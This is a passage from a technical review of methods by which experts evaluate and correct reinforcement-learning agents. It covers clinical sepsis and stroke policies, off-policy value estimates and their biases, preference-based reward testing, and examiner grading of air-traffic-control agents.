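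Twelve interaction designers tried the tool in a workshop. Novices in this kind of RL set up, trained and assessed a simulated person within one session. This is good evidence that they could use the tool, but weaker evidence that the separate measures improved their judgement.

### Reward bars

Reward decomposition splits up the value of a single action in the same way. The designers sort rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type *c*:

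Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

A display can then draw one bar per type for each action. Suppose an agent values one dose at 40 and another at 38. The bars might show 70 for survival, −20 for kidney damage and −10 for a long stay for the first dose, and 55, −5 and −12 for the second. The totals are almost equal, but a doctor can see that the agent expects the first dose to give a better chance of survival but more kidney damage.

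The bars are the agent's own forecasts, so they can be wrong. They also require a reward with several meaningful parts. The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival, so its display would have a single bar.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars in an early controlled experiment. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

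One of the four groups saw only the game. The others also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's values. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

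People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The two groups with reward bars, combined, also did significantly better than the two without. The evidence for saliency maps was weaker. Some of the bars' advantage may have come from the tutorial, which introduced them as the agent's prediction of its future score. One of the four main points in the marking scheme was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen the bars.

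The bars also exposed a real fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hurting its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit a friend, and its value estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. A single total would have hidden this fault. Only eight participants noticed it, all of them among the roughly 60 who saw the bars.

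None of the explanations was consistently best for predicting what the agent would do. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw neither explanation predicted correctly. At three others, the group that saw both explanations did worst and the group that saw neither did best. Some people who saw both tried to account for everything they had seen, while those who saw neither used a simple rule that happened to work. The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined.

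The participants were not domain experts, and most had played strategy games. Even so, the results are a reason to be careful about showing a busy doctor every available measure at once.

### Agreement with past practice

For an agent trained on doctors' records, one easy measure is how often it chooses what the doctors chose:

agreement = decisions on which agent and doctor match ÷ decisions compared

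Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, used the records of 3,051 intensive-care admissions in Amsterdam. Each day, their agent decides whether and in which of four dose ranges a patient with sepsis should receive corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation. In the test data, its choice matched the doctors' on 59% of days.

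The doctors gave no steroids on 52% of days, so a policy of never giving any would have matched them almost as often.

Low agreement may mean that the agent is wrong or that it has found something better. Researchers sometimes try to tell which by comparing deaths. In the steroid study, 22.38% of the days on which agent and doctors agreed belonged to patients who later died in intensive care, compared with 28.33% of the days on which they differed. This difference may reflect how sick the patients were rather than how good the agent's recommendations were. Doctors tended to reserve steroids for sicker patients and the agent usually recommended none, so many of the days on which they agreed were probably days when the patient was fairly well.

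Bologheanu and colleagues expected this link between steroids and severity to bias the agent towards withholding treatment. When the agent did recommend steroids, the difference in mortality was much smaller, 33.02% against 34.27%. But the figures for days with and without recommended steroids do not average to the overall figures, so their exact values may be unreliable.

Gottesman and colleagues showed that such a comparison can easily make a policy look better than it is. They plotted the death rate of sepsis patients against the difference between the dose their agent recommended and the dose doctors gave. The death rate was lowest where the two doses matched. They then drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and got curves of the same shape. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

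Severity was again the cause. Most of the doses a policy could recommend were also tiny compared with the largest, so nearly every recommendation looked like no treatment on the plot's scale. The doses of patients who had received little treatment therefore appeared to match almost any policy, and these patients were the most likely to survive.

High agreement alone is not reassuring either, because, like high fidelity, it can hide mismatches in the few states that matter most. Even an agent that always matched the doctors would repeat their hazardous decisions.

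A breakdown of the disagreements is more useful. In the stroke data, Rhee found that 57% involved statins, which lower cholesterol. The patient characteristic most closely associated with disagreement was a history of atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. A neurologist could assess these patterns. Researchers can also compare the agent's reward with an expert's ranking of outcomes to test the agent's goal rather than its actions.

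### Estimating a policy's value from old records

The more an agent departs from past practice, the less the records reveal about how well it would do. For off-policy evaluation, Sivaraman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients. At each step of a record, this method divides the probability that the agent would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would. It then multiplies the results to get the record's weight:

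wᵢ = Πₜ [π_agent(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)]

The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

If the agent would give a certain dose 80% of the time and doctors 40% of the time, each step at which a patient received that dose doubles the patient's weight. Fourteen such steps multiply it by 16,384. When stays are long, a few patients can therefore account for almost all the total weight.

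The effective sample size measures how far this has gone:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

If 100 patients all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient instead has a weight of 50 and the other 99 each have a weight of 0.1, the weights add up to 59.9 and their squares add up to 2,501. The effective sample size is then 59.9² / 2,501, or about 1.4.

If the heavily weighted patient survived (a return of 100) and the other 99 died (returns of −100), the estimate is about 67. That corresponds to a death rate of 17%, although 99% of the patients in the records died. A reader can't see this mismatch from the estimate alone, so the effective sample size should appear next to it.

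Gottesman and colleagues used "effective" in a second sense, to mean patients with weights above zero. They counted 25 such patients, and by that count all 100 patients in the example would be effective. They also tried a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state. Even under that policy, only 167 of the 3,855 patients had weights above zero, and their stays averaged 6 steps.

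Small effective sample sizes remain a problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy in which a language model proposes doses that doctors might give and a second model picks the most promising. On 500 test patients, the policy scored 0.214 higher than the doctors (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), but the effective sample size was only 1.9.

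Pei and colleagues used a doubly robust method, which starts from a model's prediction of the return and corrects it with the weighted records, so the estimate does not rest entirely on those two patients. But with so few effective patients the correction is weak, and most of the estimate comes from the model's prediction. A second method gave a similar answer, but it used the same predictions, so the agreement is not independent support. When the researchers reused the language model at another site, the estimated gain was smaller and its interval included zero. They present the results as estimates that depend on their methods, not as changes in mortality.

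Zhang and colleagues kept a larger effective sample by staying close to common treatments. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes deriving the policy from a readable model of doctors' decisions, partly to make it easier to evaluate.

### Why never treating can score well

The bias towards healthy, untreated patients can make a policy of never treating look much better than it is. Suppose doctors gave no drugs to 200 patients with mild sepsis, of whom four died, and treated 800 others, of whom 200 died. Under a policy of never treating, any record that includes a drug gets a weight of zero, so all 800 treated patients drop out of the estimate. If the other weights are roughly equal, the estimated death rate is 2%, compared with 20.4% under the doctors. If each survival scores 100 and each death −100, without discounting, never treating would average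 96 and the doctors 59.

In principle the weights correct for this. If doctors almost always treat a certain kind of patient, the rare untreated one receives a large weight and represents the others. The correction works only if the state records how sick each patient is and some very sick patients went untreated. Few such patients go untreated in intensive care, and doctors may have withheld drugs from those few for reasons missing from the records.

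Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never treating patients outscored the doctors in most of their runs with sepsis records, and suspected that the AI Clinician benefited from the same bias. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the doctors' policy was closer to never treating than the agent's was, yet had the lowest score of the three. This defence is weaker than it seems, because every record has the same weight when the doctors' policy is scored on their own decisions, so their score cannot benefit from dropping the sickest patients.

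### A reward that measures how ill the patient was

Even a perfect estimate of the return is misleading if the reward mostly reflects the patient's condition before treatment, as Rhee found in the stroke data. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the return of a fixed policy. Estimates taken directly from the agents' own action values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

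The reward depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which is closely related to how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a program to predict each patient's disability from information that excluded their treatment. The new reward counted only how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. Rhee applied the same correction to a penalty for early deterioration. The agent's advantage over the doctors fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. In a similar test with disability after one year, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

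A doctor could raise this problem without using statistics, by asking whether a patient with a mild stroke would earn a high reward whatever treatment they received.

The correction may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate, but that is too little to make such a small advantage important. The hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, so the result does not rule out gains elsewhere.

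Rhee drew up a checklist of six checks for studies of this kind:

1. Estimate the policy's value with a separate model, not just the agent's own action values.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the result.
4. Remove the patient's initial outlook from the reward.
5. Compare the result with methods that do not use RL.
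6. See whether it holds across subgroups.

The fourth check is needed even if a result passes the third, because the stroke result passed the third before the correction removed most of it. The checklist comes from experience with one registry, and Rhee leaves validating it elsewhere to future work.

### Showing doctors the records that matter most

An expert cannot review thousands of records, but may be able to review the few that an estimate depends on. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, proposed a way to find them. A transition is one step of a record: a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Its influence is the share by which the estimate would change without it:

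influence of transition j = |estimate without j − estimate| ÷ |estimate|

With importance sampling, the calculation removes whole patients instead of single steps. In the example with 100 patients, removing the only survivor would change the estimate from 67 to −100.

If no transition has an influence above a chosen threshold, the estimate passes this check. If some do, an expert judges whether each shows a typical response to treatment. The program can also find influential transitions that lead to a situation where nobody in the data took the action the policy would take next. The records then cannot support an estimate, and an expert's opinion cannot replace the missing data.

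The researchers tried this on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The policy recommended the action doctors had most often taken with the 50 most similar patients, and the reward depended mainly on the next blood pressure reading. Of 6,863 transitions in the evaluation data, six had an influence above 5%. An intensive-care doctor who worked with the team examined these six on charts that also showed what happened before and after each one.

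One transition, with an influence of 29%, began with a sharp drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. The patient was alert and passing a normal amount of urine, and their blood pressure was stable before and after the drop. The doctor concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop that did not matter. When the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal one, the program no longer flagged the transition.

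In another case, a patient suddenly became less conscious and their blood pressure worsened, but treatment appeared to start only at the next step. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. The researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and this transition also stopped being influential.

This is a good use of an expert's time, because six charts are manageable and someone who knows the ward can recognise an implausible reading. But the judgement came from only one doctor, and the records could not confirm it. The method is also better at finding isolated errors than widespread ones. The AI Clinician's data contained a shortcut that artificially ended many patients' stays, so removing any one patient might have changed the estimate very little.

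### Turning an expert's knowledge into a test

Where a simulator exists, an expert can also test whether the agent applies what it has learned consistently. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, call their method LEGIBLE. It has three steps:

1. Extract rules from the agent's behaviour. Some describe actions the agent takes in certain situations, and others describe actions it avoids.
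2. Extend the rules to related situations, using relations that a person supplies.
3. Run the agent again while forcing it to follow the extended rules, and see whether it earns more reward.

In Pac-Man, one extracted rule was to go north if there was food to the north, a certain ghost was to the west, and no wall blocked the way north or west. A person who knows the game can add that directions are interchangeable, so a similar rule, with its directions changed to match, should hold for going south. If the agent scores higher when forced to follow the southern rule, it has probably learned what to do when going north but not when going south. The rule also describes this weakness in terms the person can understand.

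The idea comes from software testing, where testers often know how two answers should be related even though they don't know the right answer. For example, a program that recognises a cat in a photograph should still recognise it after the photograph is rotated. Similarly, an expert might not know the best action in a situation but still be sure that two situations call for matching actions.

Tappler and colleagues found weaknesses this way in all 11 of their test environments, six based on Pac-Man and five on motorway driving. Medicine has fewer convenient symmetries than games and roads. The test also uses the agent's reward to evaluate each rule, so it cannot reveal that the reward itself is wrong. A rule that prevents a rare disaster may barely change the average reward, which is another reason to count violations separately.

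### What each kind of evidence can support

No estimate from records or a simulator can establish that a policy will improve care. Zhao arranges the evidence for healthcare agents as a ladder with six rungs:

| Rung | What it asks | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Experts review the states, actions and reward |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | Checks for missing data, hidden causes and rarely tried treatments |
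| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve average outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty and simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, other rewards and worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does it help in everyday work? | Silent trials, then controlled use |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring and repeated checks after deployment |

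Each rung depends on those below it, so a precise estimate cannot make up for a badly chosen reward. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 belongs on the third rung, while the objections to its reward and to the rarely tried treatments it recommends concern the first two. A good result on the third rung can justify further testing, but not a claim that patients will live longer.

Zhao proposes the ladder based on a selective review of the literature and sets no pass mark for any rung. Zhao suggests asking for more evidence when an action takes effect quickly or is hard to reverse. A program that controls a drug pump would need more evidence than a program that sends reminders.

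In a silent trial, the agent makes recommendations that the doctors treating the patient do not see. This can show whether the agent works with live data and how often it would disagree with the doctors, but not how they would respond to its advice. Once they see the advice, they may follow, change, delay or ignore it. The treatment patients receive then depends on the doctors as well as the agent, so estimates based on the agent's policy alone no longer describe that treatment.

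## Using an expert's preferences to test and change the agent

A doctor who objects to an agent's reward usually cannot write a better one, because that means deciding how many points to subtract for kidney damage compared with a death or an extra week in intensive care. It is much easier to look at two patients' courses and say which went better. A set of these judgements is enough to test a reward, and a program can learn a new reward from a larger set.

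### Ranking trajectories to test a reward

Any reward ranks trajectories by their return. If an expert ranks the same trajectories, a practitioner can count how often the two rankings agree without first training an agent, which can save a lot of time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used such a count to discard unpromising rewards for a racing agent that takes about ten days to train in full. Their preferences came from an AI model that compared recorded drives, not from an expert.

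Four trajectories make six pairs. If the two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, the plain rank correlation is:

(5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

Complete agreement gives 1, and a complete reversal gives −1.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, get the same figure in an example about a self-driving car. The reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option is a car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward ranks the other five pairs of options correctly.

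Despite the score of 0.67, an agent trained on this reward would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash to avoid standing still. The score counts every pair equally, so the expert also needs to see which pairs are in the wrong order. Here, that list would point to a simple fix, which is to raise the crash penalty above 90 points so that staying parked scores higher than risking a crash.

Muslimani and colleagues call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, which also allows for ties:

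σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. Without ties, the formula gives the plain correlation.

Ties could lower the coefficient for the AI Clinician. Suppose three patients have records of the same length. One recovers fully, one survives with severe kidney damage, and one dies. A doctor would rank them in that order, but the AI Clinician's reward gives both survivors the same return. P is then 2, Q is 0, X₀ is 1 and Y₀ is 0, so the coefficient is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

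A useful measure should not change when a practitioner rewrites the reward in an equivalent form. Muslimani and colleagues prove that theirs does not change, for tasks without a fixed end, if someone multiplies every reward by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each. It also survives a common kind of hint, in which the designer gives each state a value Φ and pays the agent for moving to states with higher values. Over a whole trajectory these payments cancel out, except for the value of the starting state:

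return with hints = original return − Φ(starting state)

The hints therefore shift two trajectories from the same start by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. If the trajectories start differently, the hints can reverse their ranking. An expert should compare trajectories that start alike, but this is difficult in medicine because each patient follows only one trajectory. Doctors would have to compare very similar patients, or several roll-outs from one starting state.

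The expert does not need to rank very many trajectories, at least in a simple game. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards on small sets of trajectories and again on a set of 1,200. The correlation between the small-set and large-set scores averaged 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. The small sets mixed poor, middling and good play, because ranking only similar trajectories cannot expose the reward's errors on other kinds of play.

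The same test would suit rewards that researchers write on behalf of others, such as those McGregor and colleagues wrote for home owners and timber companies.

### Choosing a reward with a stand-in for the expert

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 RL practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid game. The agent should eat as often as it can, but it cannot eat while thirsty. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The researchers told participants they were working with a domain expert and showed them the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips of each.

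Every participant worked under three conditions. In one they saw only the two reward formulas and the ranking. In another they also saw each reward's coefficient. In the third they saw the coefficient and a chart that compared the expert's ranking with the one each reward implied.

| | Rewards only | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 1 (low) to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
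| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Mean time | 661 seconds | 334 seconds | 393 seconds |

The differences in workload and success were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not, and the measured times exclude the work of producing a ranking. All 11 participants said one of the two conditions with the coefficient made the choice easiest, and 82% said one of them gave the most useful information. Most liked the version with the chart best. Two liked the coefficient without the chart least, because they got too little information from a single number.

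However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the game's score instead of asking a domain expert, so the study did not test whether an expert can rank trajectories consistently or whether the ranking would capture what the expert cares about. They also used the game's score to decide which reward was better, so participants who saw the coefficient had a number derived from the same measure used to judge their answers.

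Most of the choices were also clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one averaged about 30 or more. Yet over half the participants did no better than guessing when they had only the formulas. So practitioners seem to need help choosing between rewards, and the coefficient helps if the ranking is right.

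A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real use. It asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for a simulated moon landing. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Agents trained on the rewards of the six participants who saw the coefficient landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Participants with the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload, though they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

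Muslimani and colleagues then had a program learn the weights from the 148 preferences, without a practitioner adjusting them. Agents trained with the learned weights landed on the target 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the game's standard reward, so 148 preferences were not enough to recover everything that reward contains. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes explicit comparisons of this kind as costly and difficult to obtain at scale in clinical settings, so collecting many more would be a problem in a hospital.

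### Comparing groups of behaviours

Programs usually learn a reward from one pair of trajectories at a time. A model predicts a return G for each trajectory, and a formula turns the two predictions into the chance that the person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G_A) ÷ (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B))

If the predicted returns differ by 1, the person has a 73% chance of preferring the higher one, and if they differ by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the predictions to make the person's answers as likely as possible. The agent then trains on the predicted rewards and produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

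Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that teaching a simulated robot just to walk forward can take over 700 comparisons between pairs of behaviours, and that users cannot choose which pairs they see. They built a display in which users compare whole groups of behaviours.

The software first measures how similar the recorded behaviours are, allowing for differences in speed. It then merges the most similar ones into small groups, and these into larger groups. A circular chart shows the groups, with single behaviours on the inner ring and larger groups further out. Users click on two groups, watch the clips side by side, move or remove any that do not belong, and say which group is better. Coloured lines across the circle mark earlier comparisons, and grey lines mark suggested new ones, where the predictions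 of three copies of the reward model differ most.

One judgement then supplies several preferences. If the groups contain eight and five clips, the program draws eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all 40 possible pairs instead, the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated users in six tasks. Agents trained through interactive group comparison earned normalised returns 69.34% higher than agents trained on single pairs. But the simulated users chose which groups to compare using the groups' true rewards, which assumes that a person exploring the chart can reliably recognise good and bad behaviour. When both methods received the same number of preferences, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant, so much of the benefit seems to come from getting more preferences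 out of each judgement.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of RL then taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. Each gave feedback for 21 minutes with the group display and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. The average reward was about 61% higher with groups (1,043 versus 648), and seven of the ten people produced a better policy with the group display. Kompatscher and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to claim statistical significance.

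Participants also gave 86.7% more preferences with the group display than with pairs, and a smaller share of them were wrong (10.8%, compared with 12.8%). They found the group display more efficient and useful but harder to use. One participant who did well with both tools called it "more cognitively demanding".

These participants were RL practitioners following written instructions about what counts as good hopping, so the study did not test whether the method can capture an expert's own standards. Grouping could also hide the cases a doctor most needs to point out. If seven patients in a group do well and one dies from an overdose, judging the group "better" may teach the program that the overdose was acceptable, unless the doctor spots that patient and removes them. A fatal dose somewhere in a three-day chart is harder to spot than a robot falling over in a short clip.

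### Learning a readable policy and a preference together

Some of an expert's preferences are about the policy as a whole and cannot be judged from any single trajectory. For example, a hospital might want a policy that fits on one page, or one that always takes kidney function into account. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the user to compare entire policies, represented as decision trees, and use the answers to create new trees.

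Their method, PASTEL, describes each policy by a short list of features *f*, such as its average reward, its depth and its number of leaves. The user's preference is a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and the value of a policy to that user is the weighted sum:

value = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

Milani and colleagues give the example of a lender whose weights are 0.3 for the approval rate and 0.8 for fairness. If one policy scores 0.9 for approvals and 0.5 for fairness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8, their weighted totals are 0.67 and 0.82, so the lender would prefer the second.

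The program does not know the weights at first. It starts with several different guesses and a collection of trees that imitate a trained agent, then repeats these steps:

1. Set aside any tree that another tree matches or beats on every feature and clearly beats on at least one. Asking about it would reveal nothing about how the user trades one feature against another.
2. Choose the two remaining trees for which the user's answer is hardest to predict. For each pair, the program works out how either answer would change its guesses, and picks the pair for which the two results differ most.
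3. Ask the user which tree they prefer, and adjust every guess towards the answer.
4. Run an evolutionary search for each guess. The search favours the trees with the highest value, swaps branches between them, and makes random changes such as replacing a test or cutting off a branch. After several generations, the new trees join the collection.

After the last question, the program chooses the final tree by a vote among its guesses about the user's preferences. The user can also inspect the weights, which is an advantage over a neural network's predictions. A doctor who sees a large weight on shallow trees and a small one on performance can say that the program has their preferences wrong.

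Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on balancing a pole on a cart (20 questions) and driving around potholes (40 questions). They scored each final tree from 0 to 1, where 1 means the best tree their search could find if it knew the user's weights. PASTEL averaged 0.987 on the pole task and 0.977 on the pothole task, well above both a method that considered only reward and one that kept the preferred tree from each comparison and compared it next with a random one.

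They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the evolutionary search, the scores fell to 0.887 and 0.935. Asking all the questions first and searching afterwards made no difference for the pole but lowered the score for the potholes to 0.716, probably because the early trees were too poor to ask useful questions about. Choosing the questions carefully hardly mattered, since randomly chosen pairs gave 0.988 and 0.971.

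All the users were simulated. For each task, a program answered the questions using 35 sets of weights, with some random error. These users cared only about the four features the method measures, their preferences never changed, and their answers followed the same kind of formula that PASTEL assumes. A real expert may care about something nobody listed, and PASTEL would then attribute the choice to whichever listed feature happened to correlate with it. The scores near 1 show that the search works under favourable assumptions, but they are little evidence of whether a doctor would be happy with the tree.

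Treating performance as one feature among several is also risky, because a user who keeps choosing the tree that is easier to read could end up with a policy that is worse for patients. A hospital would first need to set a minimum standard of performance, then use preferences to choose only among the trees that meet it.

### Checking whether a correction helped

Feedback can make an agent worse, because a correction that fixes one case can spoil others. Somebody therefore has to compare the new policy with the old one, whether the feedback came from a single user or a panel of examiners.

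*Assessing Policy Updates* reports an experiment on how to show people such a change. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the results of 280. The agent moved around a grid, where it earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step it took. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and corrected any action they disagreed with. The program then searched a small set of ready-made policies and proposed the one that agreed with most of the corrections so far.

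Participants next saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent better or worse. Four groups saw different things:

- One group saw no demonstration. A message announced the update, and the new policy took over automatically.
- Another saw both policies on the board where they had just given feedback.
- A third group saw them on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
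- The last group saw them on a board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call a salient contrast.

The last group was best at choosing the policy with the higher average score over all 18 boards, by a statistically significant margin over each of the others. The group that saw the feedback board again was better at judging which policy did best on that board. These two groups differed most on harmful updates.

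| Correct choices | Feedback board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates, judged over all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the feedback board again accepted 58% of the updates that made the agent worse overall. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. That is plausible, and the assumption was usually right in this experiment, where 65% of updates in the group without demonstrations improved the average score. But the feedback board may also have misled people who were watching carefully. Updates improved the score on that board 74% of the time, so participants will sometimes have seen a real improvement without being able to tell that the agent had got worse on other boards. A doctor who checks a corrected agent only on the patient who prompted the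 correction could make the same mistake.

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. More people chose the agent in the salient-contrast group than in the other groups, but only the difference from the random-board group was statistically significant. Trust was better placed in the salient-contrast group, where people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves. The other groups did not show this difference.

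The final agents in the salient-contrast group were also better. They scored an average of 9.77, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group without demonstrations. The comparison with the group without demonstrations is not entirely fair, because people in that group could not reject an update.

Participants' own ratings would not have identified the best display. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw demonstrations. Participants rated the feedback board 5.06 and the salient contrast 4.55 for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent. This makes sense because the feedback board does show that change, but it doesn't show whether the change was good overall, so an expert would benefit from seeing both displays.

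Choosing the contrasting case may be difficult outside a game. The researchers used the true scoring rule to pick the board with the largest difference, and anyone who has that rule can calculate which policy is better without asking a person. When the expert's standards are not written down, a program could look for cases where the two policies choose different actions, though many of those differences may not matter. One striking case can also mislead if the new policy does much better there and slightly worse everywhere else. The participants were not domain experts, and they had a published list of points to judge by, which a doctor comparing two sepsis policies would not have.

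## Assessing an agent as a trainee would be assessed

Air traffic control also has no published list of criteria for judging an agent, but every new controller must pass an examination. NATS, the company that controls much of the UK's airspace, has adapted this examination so that its instructors can grade software. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting procedure, Machine Basic Training, and the first grades it produced.

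The procedure is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers manage a block of airspace, called a sector, by issuing clearances, which instruct an aircraft to change its height, heading or speed. Their current tools predict flight paths and warn of conflicts but do not suggest what to do. The project is building agents that choose clearances.

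The project's simulator counts safety breaches, fuel burned, clearances issued and aircraft that leave the sector at the wrong height. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) argues that these counts do not fully capture whether the agent's aims are appropriate.

### From a training course to a test for software

The original course lasts five months. Trainees control about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and instructors grade them on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Controlling covers a trainee's skill in directing aircraft. Coordination means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

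The version for software works as follows:

1. Controllers and instructors set the scope. In 15 workshops they went through the 39 course objectives that practical exercises can measure, each of which traces back to UK regulations. They kept most of those on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. They left out human factors and almost all of communication, since the agents send text commands instead of speaking to pilots.
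2. Developers practise. They can run their agents on the course's practice exercises as often as they like and ask instructors to comment.
3. NATS holds back the examination exercises, as it does for trainees.
4. The agent controls three examination exercises of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches.
5. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.
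6. A certified assessor reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all of them to pass.

The assessor examines every grade below "fully achieved", along with the instructor's reasons for it, rather than applying a fixed pass mark. A small isolated mistake is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated mistake may show that the candidate's technique is wrong.

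If aircraft flew differently in the project's simulator than in the college's, a conflict an instructor had designed might disappear, and the examination would be unfair. Carvell and colleagues therefore replayed trainees' recorded clearances and compared the flight paths. In the three examination exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within the limits instructors had suggested, which were 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically. The researchers checked the rest by hand.

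### How far instructors agree

Grades are of little use if they depend mainly on who gives them. To test whether the grades did, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, which included both runs by agents and real trainees' runs replayed in the simulator.

One measure of their agreement, the mean Spearman's rho, was 0.59. Spearman's rho compares the order in which two instructors place the same runs:

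ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of runs and *d* is the difference between the two ranks a run received. Tied grades, which are common on a four-point scale, need a corrected formula. Like the rank correlation used to test rewards, this one ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The mean is taken over all pairs of instructors.

Suppose one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same runs 2, 1, 5, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 0.6, almost the value in the study. The two instructors agree on which run is better in seven of the ten possible pairs.

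The other measure, Kendall's W, was 0.64. It takes all the instructors together by adding up the ranks that each run received:

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

Here *m* is the number of instructors, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each run's total and the average total. If all the instructors agree, the totals are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. In the example, the totals are 3, 3, 8, 7 and 9, so S is 32 and W is 0.8.

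W is higher than ρ in the example although both describe the same two rankings. This is because W does not fall to zero when instructors grade at random. It then averages 1/*m*, which is 0.5 for two instructors and 0.14 for seven. A simple formula converts one measure into the other:

mean ρ = (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

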